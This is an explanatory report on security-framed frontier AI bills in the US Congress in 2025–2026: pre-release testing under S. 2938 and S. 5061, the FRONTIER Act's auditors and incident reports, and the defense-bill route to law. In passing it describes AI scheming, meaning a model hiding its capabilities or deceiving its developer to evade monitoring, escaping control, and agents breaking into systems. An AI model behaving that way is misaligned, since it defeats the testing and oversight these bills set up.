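# National-security framing of frontier AI bills in the US Congress, 2025–2026

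## What is a security-framed frontier AI bill, and how does one become law?

Since 2024, members of the US Congress who want to limit the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence have increasingly written their bills as national-security measures. Some of these bills would have the federal government test AI models before companies release them. Others would protect AI developers against theft and sabotage, check where exported AI chips end up, or restrict chip sales to China. Congress passes few bills of any kind, and most of the AI legislation it has passed has been part of one large annual defense bill.

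Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A statute needs a more precise definition, so drafters often set a threshold for the computation used to train a model or for the developer's revenue. A bill has a frontier-risk aim if its purpose is to prevent severe harm from such models: help with weapons development, major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the system. A bill is security-framed if its sponsors present it as protecting the nation against adversaries or attacks, rather than as consumer protection or AI ethics.

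A bill's aim and its framing can differ. The defense act for fiscal 2026, for example, keeps models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek out of the Defense Department (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). That is plainly a security measure, but it does not address whether an American model could help someone build a weapon.

### Three dangers under one word

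Sponsors use "security" to refer to at least three dangers. One is that an American company's model could cause harm, for example by giving a terrorist group usable instructions for making a pathogen. A Senate bill of December 2024, described below, would have let a federal office block the release of such a model.

Another risk is that an adversary steals or buys the means to build a dangerous system. It could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and would then have the model itself. It might also buy the chips developers use to train models. According to Kraus, Section 6601 of the fiscal 2026 defense act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

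The remaining danger is that the government's own AI fails in use. Section 1533 of the same act requires the Defense Department to build a common framework for assessing the models it uses (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026).

The rules meant to address these dangers burden different groups. Testing before release falls on AI companies, export limits fall on chipmakers and their customers, and rules for military software fall mainly on the Pentagon and its contractors. A legislator can therefore support many "AI security" measures without voting to let the government stop an American company from releasing a product.

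### The setting in early 2025

Security framing predates the Trump administration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined its main target, the "dual-use foundation model", by the danger it posed to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). The definition's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

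The order also based its reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, a law on securing industrial supply for national defense. Developers of such models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting rules did not give the department power to stop a release.

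President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office (The White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency.

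The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also examine adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, track the state of international competition, and work for American dominance of AI standards. In the same statement, Lutnick complained that censorship and regulation had long been used "under the guise of national security". So the administration accepted security as a reason to test models but distrusted it as a reason to regulate them.

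Observers disagree about how much the renaming changed. FedScoop, a government technology news outlet, found that the body's main role stayed more or less the same. Carvao (2025) interpreted the new name as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. The list of duties gives some support to both views. CAISI still tested American models, but it also had tasks aimed at getting ahead of competitors, and the list of examples no longer included loss of human control.

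A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety to AI security. That contrast is somewhat overstated, because much of Biden's order dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and the protection of model weights. The preference for voluntary measures has been a more consistent feature of the Trump years. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, but it did not require licenses. The research service left Congress to consider whether to make testing a legal requirement.

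Competition with China gave sponsors a second reason to choose security language. Critics could say that a bill that slowed American developers helped a rival, so it was useful for sponsors to say that their bill protected an American lead. The sponsors of one bill had made that argument in its title before Trump took office.

### An early model: the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024, Republican Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616 with Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. The announcement from Hassan's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the bill as dealing exclusively with national security. Its headline emphasized risk, while the bill's own title was about dominance.

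The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in the Biden order. A covered model must also be available to users in the United States and be either general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber operations. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. The office would work with eight named agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration. The bill would authorize $50 million for the office.

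Review of a model would have run as follows:

1. The office designs a test of whether a model raises chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a baseline. The baseline is what a person could do without access to such a model.
2. A developer that wants to deploy a covered model runs the test itself, then sends the results to the office with written notice.
3. The under secretary may open a review, and must finish it within 90 days of accepting the notice. Reviewers score the results against a standard rubric and judge whether the safeguards suffice.
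4. If the remaining risk to national security is too high, the under secretary may prohibit deployment, with an explanation. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and each of these has its own 90-day limit.

Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison. Lesser violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The bill also addressed theft and foreign access. Developers would have had to follow federal cybersecurity standards for protecting model weights. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud companies renting out computing power would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including who ultimately owned them and where they would use the product. Owners of very large data centers would have had to report their locations. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, again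 matching the Biden order. At full capacity, such a data center would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to people outside the developer's custody. This includes releasing an open-source model, but a company could use a dangerous model internally without triggering a review. The under secretary could require tests only for the five listed risks, which do not include loss of human control. *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, an advocacy group's announcement by MacKenzie, nonetheless presented the bill as a safeguard against both the misuse and the "misalignment" of powerful models, meaning a system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. The bill's text is narrower than that. It covers undesirable behavior by a model only where the behavior bears on one of the five risks, though the office would also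 have studied "unforeseen challenges and new risks" every two years.

The sponsors also overstated the bill's protections for developers. The Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”* (2024) promised a "presumption of approval" and compared the review to CFIUS, the interagency committee that screens foreign investments for security risks. No clause expressly creates that presumption, but the bill's structure has a similar effect because developers need no approval and only a prohibition makes deployment unlawful. The bill also doesn't expressly bar deployment during a review, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

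The bill had no time to advance. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists introduction as the bill's only action. The 118th Congress adjourned for good on 3 January 2025, fifteen days after the bill was introduced (Congressional Record, *Daily Digest*, 2025). The bill's central idea returned in later bills, including the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

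### The ordinary route to law

The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages and explains that many bills do not follow them in order.

**Referral.** After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee that handles the subject. S. 5616 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Committees receive far more bills than they can take up, so the chair chooses which ones to consider. Most bills that fail do so at this stage, without a vote.

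**Committee vote.** If the chair wants the bill to advance, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill.

**Floor vote.** In the House, majority-party leaders decide which bills reach the floor. They can use "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires two-thirds of those voting. They can also use a special rule, which sets terms for that bill and lets it pass by simple majority. In the Senate, a bill can move quickly if nobody objects. If one senator objects, supporters usually need 60 votes and several days of floor time to force a decision, so a single objection may kill a bill of middling importance.

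The House and Senate must pass identical text. The second chamber may accept the first chamber's bill unchanged, the two may trade amendments, or they may appoint a conference committee to write a compromise.

The President has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and rarely succeeds, so sponsors generally have to satisfy the White House long before the bill reaches the President.

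Few bills get through. The National Archives' *119th Congress* counts 72 public laws from the session that ran from January 2025 to January 2026.

### Why the defense bill is a shortcut

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending each year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row for which Congress enacted one, and the fiscal 2026 act followed in December 2025. Because the NDAA is almost certain to pass, sponsors of smaller bills want their text included in it. The NDAA also covers matters well beyond the armed forces. Basumallik and colleagues cite the fiscal 2019 act, which effectively barred the government from using equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. A bill is "absorbed" when its text, whole or altered, becomes part of a larger bill.

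AI provisions are harder to block when they are bundled into the annual defense bill. A senator who dislikes a stand-alone AI bill can object and make its supporters find 60 votes and a week of floor time. If the same text is in the final defense bill, that senator has to oppose the whole package, which authorized $883.7 billion for fiscal 2025. Kraus finds that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has happened in these annual defense authorization acts.

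Lawmakers can add or remove text at several points. Each chamber's armed services committee writes its own version of the bill, starting from drafts by its subcommittee chairs and full committee chair. Members then amend those drafts in markup, which the Senate committee usually holds behind closed doors.

In the House, the armed services committee also typically asks for a letter before a member offers a committee amendment on a subject that belongs to another committee, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the letter, the other committee's chair gives up the right to review the amendment. The same practice applies to such text in the chairs' drafts. A chair who withholds the letter can therefore keep an AI provision out without casting a vote.

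The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor. It has sometimes allowed hundreds, and the House adopts many of them in blocks. Senators usually settle their list of amendments by unanimous agreement, and the list sometimes has more than a hundred. In either chamber, the bill's leaders may combine agreed changes into a package called a manager's amendment, and a small AI measure can pass in one almost unnoticed.

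In the final negotiation, leaders of the two chambers reconcile their versions through a conference committee or by exchanging drafts. Neither chamber can amend a conference report, so whatever the negotiators remove stays out for that year. For example, an attempt to preempt state AI laws, meaning to override them with federal law, was dropped shortly before the fiscal 2026 act passed, according to Basumallik and colleagues. An earlier version of that act also defined artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks, but the enacted text uses the term without defining it, according to Kraus.

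### The deadline and the scale of outcomes

A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027 (Office of Representative Grijalva, *119th United States Congress*, 2025). A bill introduced in 2025 remained pending through 2026 without being reintroduced, but one that is unfinished in January 2027 lapses, even if a committee or a whole chamber has approved it, and sponsors must start over with a new bill. TechCongress, which places technology experts in congressional offices, describes how this deadline pushes lawmakers to combine several measures into one bill in the last weeks. Writing in July 2026, Basumallik and colleagues expected that, in an election year, few bills besides the defense bill would be available to carry other measures.

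Reports that a bill has "passed" or "advanced" can mean very different things. The sections that follow use six grades:

| Outcome | What has happened | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Sponsors have circulated text | A member must introduce it |
| Introduced | The bill has a number and usually a committee | The committee chair must take it up |
| Approved by committee | A majority of the committee has voted for it | Leaders must find floor time |
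| Passed by one chamber | The House or the Senate has voted for it | The other chamber must pass the same text |
| Carried in a pending defense bill | A version of the NDAA contains the text | It must survive the final negotiation, and the NDAA must become law |
| Enacted | The text is law, alone or inside a larger act | Agencies must carry it out |

The fifth grade is less clear-cut than the others because a provision in one committee's version of the NDAA has much weaker backing than one that both chambers have passed, so the version and date matter. A bill can also have two grades at once if it is stuck in committee under its own number while its text advances in the NDAA. Even if that NDAA becomes law, the original bill lapses when that Congress ends, and a search for its number alone will show that it failed.

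## Which bills would have the government test AI models before release?

Two bills in the 119th Congress would require frontier AI developers to give government testers access to their models. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which would assign the testing to the Department of Energy. In July 2026, Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5061, which would assign it to the National Security Agency (NSA). Both bills would penalize developers that withhold a model from the testers. Unlike Senator Romney's 2024 bill, neither would let officials prohibit a model that tests badly.

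### S. 2938: tests at the Energy Department

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) opens by listing dangers to national security, public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. Hawley promoted the bill in similar terms, saying in FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* that Congress must not let "our national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" come second to AI. The bill is therefore only partly framed around security, although it clearly aims to address risks from frontier AI.

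The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary of Energy may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, so the threshold is hard to change. A model trained with less computation is exempt however dangerous it is, and developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. The drafters knew this, since they told the department to account for gains in "algorithmic efficiency" when it recommends a permanent system, but they did not build those gains into the definition.

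Each covered developer must take part in the testing program and, on request, give the department what it needs to run it. The bill says this may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- the model weights
- the interface or other software that puts the model to use
- detailed information about training and architecture

This material is nearly everything of value that a company owns. Anyone who stole the department's copy would have the model, but the bill has no clause on how the department must protect the material.

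Under S. 2938, a company becomes a covered developer by "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could ask for materials long before a product exists. The bill would therefore give the government some view of models that a company builds for sale but is still using only in-house, though it would not stop that use. Romney's bill applied only once a developer wanted to deploy a model.

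An Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program inside the Energy Department would offer standardized, classified tests to estimate how likely a given system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers weaponization by a foreign adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, loss of control, and "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators, for example by hiding what it can do. It also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets. Testers would have to try to break a model's safeguards at least as hard as real attackers would, using red teams with comparable skill. The program would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations where feasible. It would then give the developer a formal report on the risks found.

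Loss of control was not among the five risks in Romney's bill, so its inclusion is a real change, but the definition is very loose. One of its seven alternatives is that a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". That would cover any chatbot that ignores a request to keep an answer short, so testers would have to decide which failures matter.

The clause most open to misreading bars anyone from deploying an advanced system unless they are "in compliance" with the duties to participate and to hand over materials. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) refers to "approval", but the bill contains no approval step. A developer could cooperate fully, be told in a report that its model would help a terrorist build a weapon, and still lawfully release the model the next day.

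The bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no deadline for finishing a test. If the department decided that participating means waiting for its results, a slow test would delay a release indefinitely. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the bill's ban on deployment without participation would take effect immediately. For up to three months, developers would have to join a program that might not exist. Because "deploy" includes selling access, the ban would probably also apply to models already on the market.

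The bill sets a penalty of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum, for violating either the duties or the bar.

The tests in S. 2938 are partly meant to gather evidence for a later, stronger law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, and then update it at least yearly. In it, the Secretary would have to address standards, certification and licensing, say whether a new office or agency is needed, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically.

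The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long stretches toward broad goals, can match or exceed people across most mental tasks, and might be able to alter itself in ways that escape human control. The second condition is lower than the word "superintelligence" suggests, since matching people is enough. The program must help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent and must develop options in case that seems likely, including "potential nationalization". The bill would not authorize nationalizing a company, but it is unusual for a bill with a Republican lead sponsor to mention the idea.

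The program ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it.

### S. 5061: access for the National Security Agency

Sen. Mark Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his bill reflects that role. Warner's office (2026) announced it under a heading about strengthening national security, alongside separate bills on workers and other subjects. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) described the bill's core as mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, though "mandatory access" would be more exact.

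The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require providers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. Access would include the weights and the files and software needed to run the model. The bill doesn't specify which tests the NSA must run or require it to finish them within the 21 days. The agency would have to share guidance based on testing before release, but the guidance would be voluntary, and the provider could release the model after the 21 days whatever the NSA had found.

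The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. A model counts if it performs at a high level, or could be modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This definition covers small but dangerous models, which a fixed compute threshold can miss, and that is the main weakness of such thresholds. However, a developer may not know that its model has such a capability until someone has tested it.

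A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST would have to develop evaluations that determine which capabilities count as dangerous. It would also write best practices on published model documentation, cybersecurity, risks from a company's own staff, and spending on safety research. NIST, the Commerce Secretary, the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency would each choose at least one member. The Commerce Secretary would add outside experts, some from AI companies and some with no ties to any. Members would need a Top Secret clearance, and anyone refused one would lose the seat.

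The board does not clear individual models for release and has no deadline for its evaluations, although it must be set up within 90 days and adopt bylaws within 120. The 21-day rule has no delayed start, so it could apply to companies before the board has decided which models are covered.

The test bed would be a secure computing environment at the NSA where outsiders could study a model before its public release. Companies, federal bodies and qualified independent experts would have subsidized access. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could check how a new model affects their own systems. Researchers could publish their findings, within limits that protect classified and proprietary information. The bill also directs the NSA to draw on resources provided under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, but that instruction is outdated because President Trump revoked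 the order eighteen months before Warner introduced the bill.

Sen. Mark Warner has been working toward this since at least May 2024, when his office (2024) announced a bill to create an AI security center at the NSA with a research test bed. Congress then put such a center into law in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2025. S. 5061 would impose a new duty on private companies and tie it to that center, which is much harder to pass than creating the center was.

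A provider that skips the 21-day step faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available. Before acting, the Attorney General must give the provider notice and seven days to fix the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, because other people will already have copies.

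The bill also creates a public registry of frontier models and requires providers to register before release. PRIA's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, a bill-tracking page that identifies the bill as S. 5061, describes the fine as also covering failure to register. In the U.S. Senate text, the fine applies only to the 21-day access rule, so a company that gave access but never registered would face no stated penalty.

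The table sets the two bills beside Romney's.

| | S. 5616 (Romney, 2024) | S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | S. 5061 (Warner, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, with conditions on use | More than 10^26 operations | Dangerous capabilities, with no compute figure |
| Government body | New office in Commerce | Energy Department | NSA, with a risk board in Commerce |
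| Timing | Review within 90 days | No time limit on tests | Access at least 21 days before release |
| Can officials block a model that tests badly? | Yes | No | No |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million a day, or prison for deploying a prohibited model | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply |

### The Warner bill of autumn 2026

PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. This appears to be a separate bill from S. 5061, because the titles differ and, according to PRIA, S. 5061 still had no cosponsors in late August.

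The contents overlap heavily, though. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) describes a bill from the same three senators that would set up an AI safety board under the Commerce Department and require companies to share new models with the government before public release. Because the sponsors, subject and timing match, this is very likely the bill PYMNTS names, and very likely a reworking of Warner's July text.

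The three senators tried to force a vote on it just before the October recess. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican's objection ended the attempt. Two smaller, unopposed Warner bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate and went to the House.

Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn also put a testing clause into a draft of March 2026.

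### What the fines would cost a developer

A year of fines at the minimum rate would total $365 million under S. 2938 and $36.5 million under S. 5061. For a hypothetical leading developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, those fines would be about 0.7 percent and 0.07 percent of revenue, respectively.

That developer earns about $137 million a day. If only a tenth of its revenue depends on having the new model on sale, each day of waiting costs it nearly $14 million, while the daily fine for releasing early is $1 million or $100,000, depending on the bill. Under Warner's bill, releasing a model 21 days early could bring in about $288 million and cost $2.1 million in minimum fines, so a company that considered only the money would release early and pay the fines.

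The bar on deployment matters more than the fine. If the fine were the only penalty for not cooperating, a company could pay $1 million a day to keep the testers out. The bar makes the release itself unlawful, so a company that intends to obey the law earns nothing from the model until it cooperates. Business customers, investors and federal agencies would also have reasons to avoid a product that its maker had no right to sell. The requirement in S. 5061 to withdraw the model has a similar effect, but only after the government has noticed the breach.

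The only remedy in S. 2938 for violating the bar is the fine. The bill does not mention court orders to take a model down, so it is unclear what more the government could do if a company openly broke the law.

### Energy, the NSA or Commerce

The choice of agency affects what the tests are likely to find. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has staff who can judge whether a model's advice on a weapon would work, and secure buildings where they can discuss it. It is much less suited to the other half of S. 2938's list, because weapons laboratories have no experience that would help them measure whether a model erodes labor markets or civil liberties.

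For the NSA, the natural subjects are cyberattacks and foreign theft. As an intelligence service, it may also prefer to keep a flaw it finds secret and use it against foreign targets, an interest the other two agencies lack. The government weighs that choice through an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and S. 5061 orders a review of whether that process can handle flaws in AI systems. But the access clause does not limit what the NSA may do with what it learns from a company's model.

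One advantage of having the Commerce Department test models is that its testing center, CAISI, was already working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by June 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies may be franker with a standards office than with an intelligence agency. But the department must also promote the industry it would be testing.

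Most later proposals put the Commerce Department in charge. The House draft that Broadband Breakfast describes would write CAISI into law and put it in charge of oversight. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a 7 October 2026 plan from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Under the plan, NIST would set the standards, and government and independent experts would test models continuously. Independent auditors would check that a developer met federal safeguards before it released a covered model. The plan is not yet a bill, but unlike S. 2938 and S. 5061, it would tie release to meeting a standard.

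### The voluntary alternative

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and some senators wanted to put that approach into law. In February 2026, a bipartisan group revived the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would authorize CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks with industry and would create test beds with the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

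Executive Order 14409, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, went further in June 2026 by asking companies for access to their models up to 30 days before a wider release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) dates the order to 1 June, though other accounts say 2 June. On 2 June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules, which called for a stronger CAISI and federal preemption of state laws.

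The order and Warner's bill both give the government early access to a model, and neither requires a license. But under the order, a company can decline the government's request without penalty, and a president can revoke the order in a day, as happened to Biden's.

Within two months, critics were also complaining that outsiders could not tell how the voluntary system worked. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner's office announced a letter from five Democratic senators that questioned the standards for judging a model's security risk and called the administration's handling of recent Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain "the framework", apparently the one for these reviews, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI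 focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Some of the criticism is ordinary opposition from the other party, but a developer still cannot prepare for a standard it doesn't know.

### Objections to compulsory testing

House Speaker Mike Johnson argues that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). For pre-release testing, the practical concern is delay. This objection is weak against Warner's bill, because its 21 days are fewer than the 30 that the President's own order allows for, and a company can use the time for its final checks. The objection is stronger against S. 2938, which sets no limit on how long a test may take. A fixed deadline, like the 90 days in Romney's bill, would address most of it.

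Secrecy is harder to fix. S. 2938 makes its tests classified, so the public would have to trust that the department had tested models properly. The secrecy is there for a good reason, because a published account of how a model helped make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the government could publish much of its testing method without publishing the results. Congress would still receive the lessons from S. 2938's tests every year, and S. 5061 would let some outside researchers publish. The dispute over the June order suggests that voluntary testing is no more open.

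A third doubt is whether any agency could do the testing. S. 2938 gives the Energy Department 90 days to build a program able to attack the world's most advanced models, but authorizes no money for it. S. 5061 offers subsidized access to a test bed, also without authorizing funds. Romney's bill set aside $50 million for its office, and the House draft of June 2026 would give CAISI $300 million over three years. Congress often creates a program first and funds it later through separate spending bills. But a testing office without staff would either clear models without testing them or delay their release, and S. 2938 does not specify which.

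The burden on smaller firms depends on how each bill defines what it covers. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is very expensive, so S. 2938 would cover few small companies for models they train themselves. Some could come under the bill by accident, because it also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system. A start-up that adapts a large open model might then owe the government the same cooperation as the company that built it. Warner's capability test could also cover a small specialist firm, such as one working in biology, though the firm could contest the need to register. S. 2938's fines are flat, so they would take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, a year of the minimum fine would take 73 percent of it. The House draft places its binding requirements on developers above that revenue figure,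 which would exempt small firms, even one with a dangerous model.

### How far S. 2938 got

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, although the Energy Department would run the testing program. The bill had one sponsor from each party and the support of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In the FedScoop report, the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the bill as "a serious attempt" at accountability.

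Almost a year later, the bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, in a letter that Solender reported on 15 September 2026. They cited recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites and systems, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their argument had narrowed since 2025. The passages Solender quotes are about attacks on the country's computer systems and do not mention jobs or civil liberties.

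The obstacles were the committee, the calendar and the President. The committee's chair, Republican Ted Cruz, was busy negotiating a different measure with Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and one idea in those talks was to let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past Election Day. Trump said on 14 September that existing law gave the government the tools it needed, and in a post the same day he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

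Two weeks later, the Cruz talks had stalled as well, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 29 September 2026). Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. The September letter is the last reported step for S. 2938, so the bill is still graded "introduced". It has until January 2027 to advance.

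## What became of the broader oversight bills of 2026?

On 23 July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would let a federal official stop a company from running a dangerous AI model. Neither S. 2938 nor S. 5061 includes that power. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would also set up a permanent system of risk plans, outside checks and incident reports. The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, came from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Three senior senators negotiated a further measure in September. By early December, none of these had become law, and Democrats had won control of the next Congress in the November election.

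### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A developer's duties increase with its size, which is measured together with that of its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has started training a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model and report serious incidents |
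| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish a risk framework, hire an outside auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A company must meet both conditions to enter a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion without selling anything would have only the basic duties, no matter how dangerous its work was.

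The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to write the rules, receive the reports and license the verifiers. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, whereas Senator Romney's 2024 bill required Senate confirmation for a similar post. The under secretary could raise but not lower the compute threshold by regulation. The bill therefore shares a weakness with S. 2938, because dangerous models below the threshold would stay exempt until Congress passed a new law.

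The bill is concerned with "catastrophic risk", which it defines much more narrowly than S. 2938 defines "adverse AI incident". The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: the model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover harm to jobs or civil liberties.

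### Frameworks, auditors and incident reports

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish a risk framework and start following it. The framework would have to explain which capabilities the company considers dangerous, how it tests for them, how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally, and how it protects model weights. The under secretary would set minimum requirements for the framework.

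The bill provides for two kinds of outside check. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that a large developer's auditor only certifies that the company follows its own framework. A very large developer must also hire an "independent verification organization", which judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. These verifiers would see unredacted records and report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier another seven to say whether it was adequate.

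No clause expressly requires the company to carry out a verifier's recommendations, though the rules the under secretary must write on "circumstances mandating corrective action" might do so. Otherwise, the verifier's strongest step is to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, which it must do within 72 hours of finding one.

The verifier's standard is also weaker than it sounds, and less cautious than most people would want from a regulator. A company's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Read literally, this would allow a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, because the expected loss is only $10 billion.

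Verifiers work for the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and yearly reports by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. A verifier could also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk little besides its license.

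Every frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. These incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, so the bill would cover many events far short of a catastrophe. Large developers would also have to send the under secretary a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

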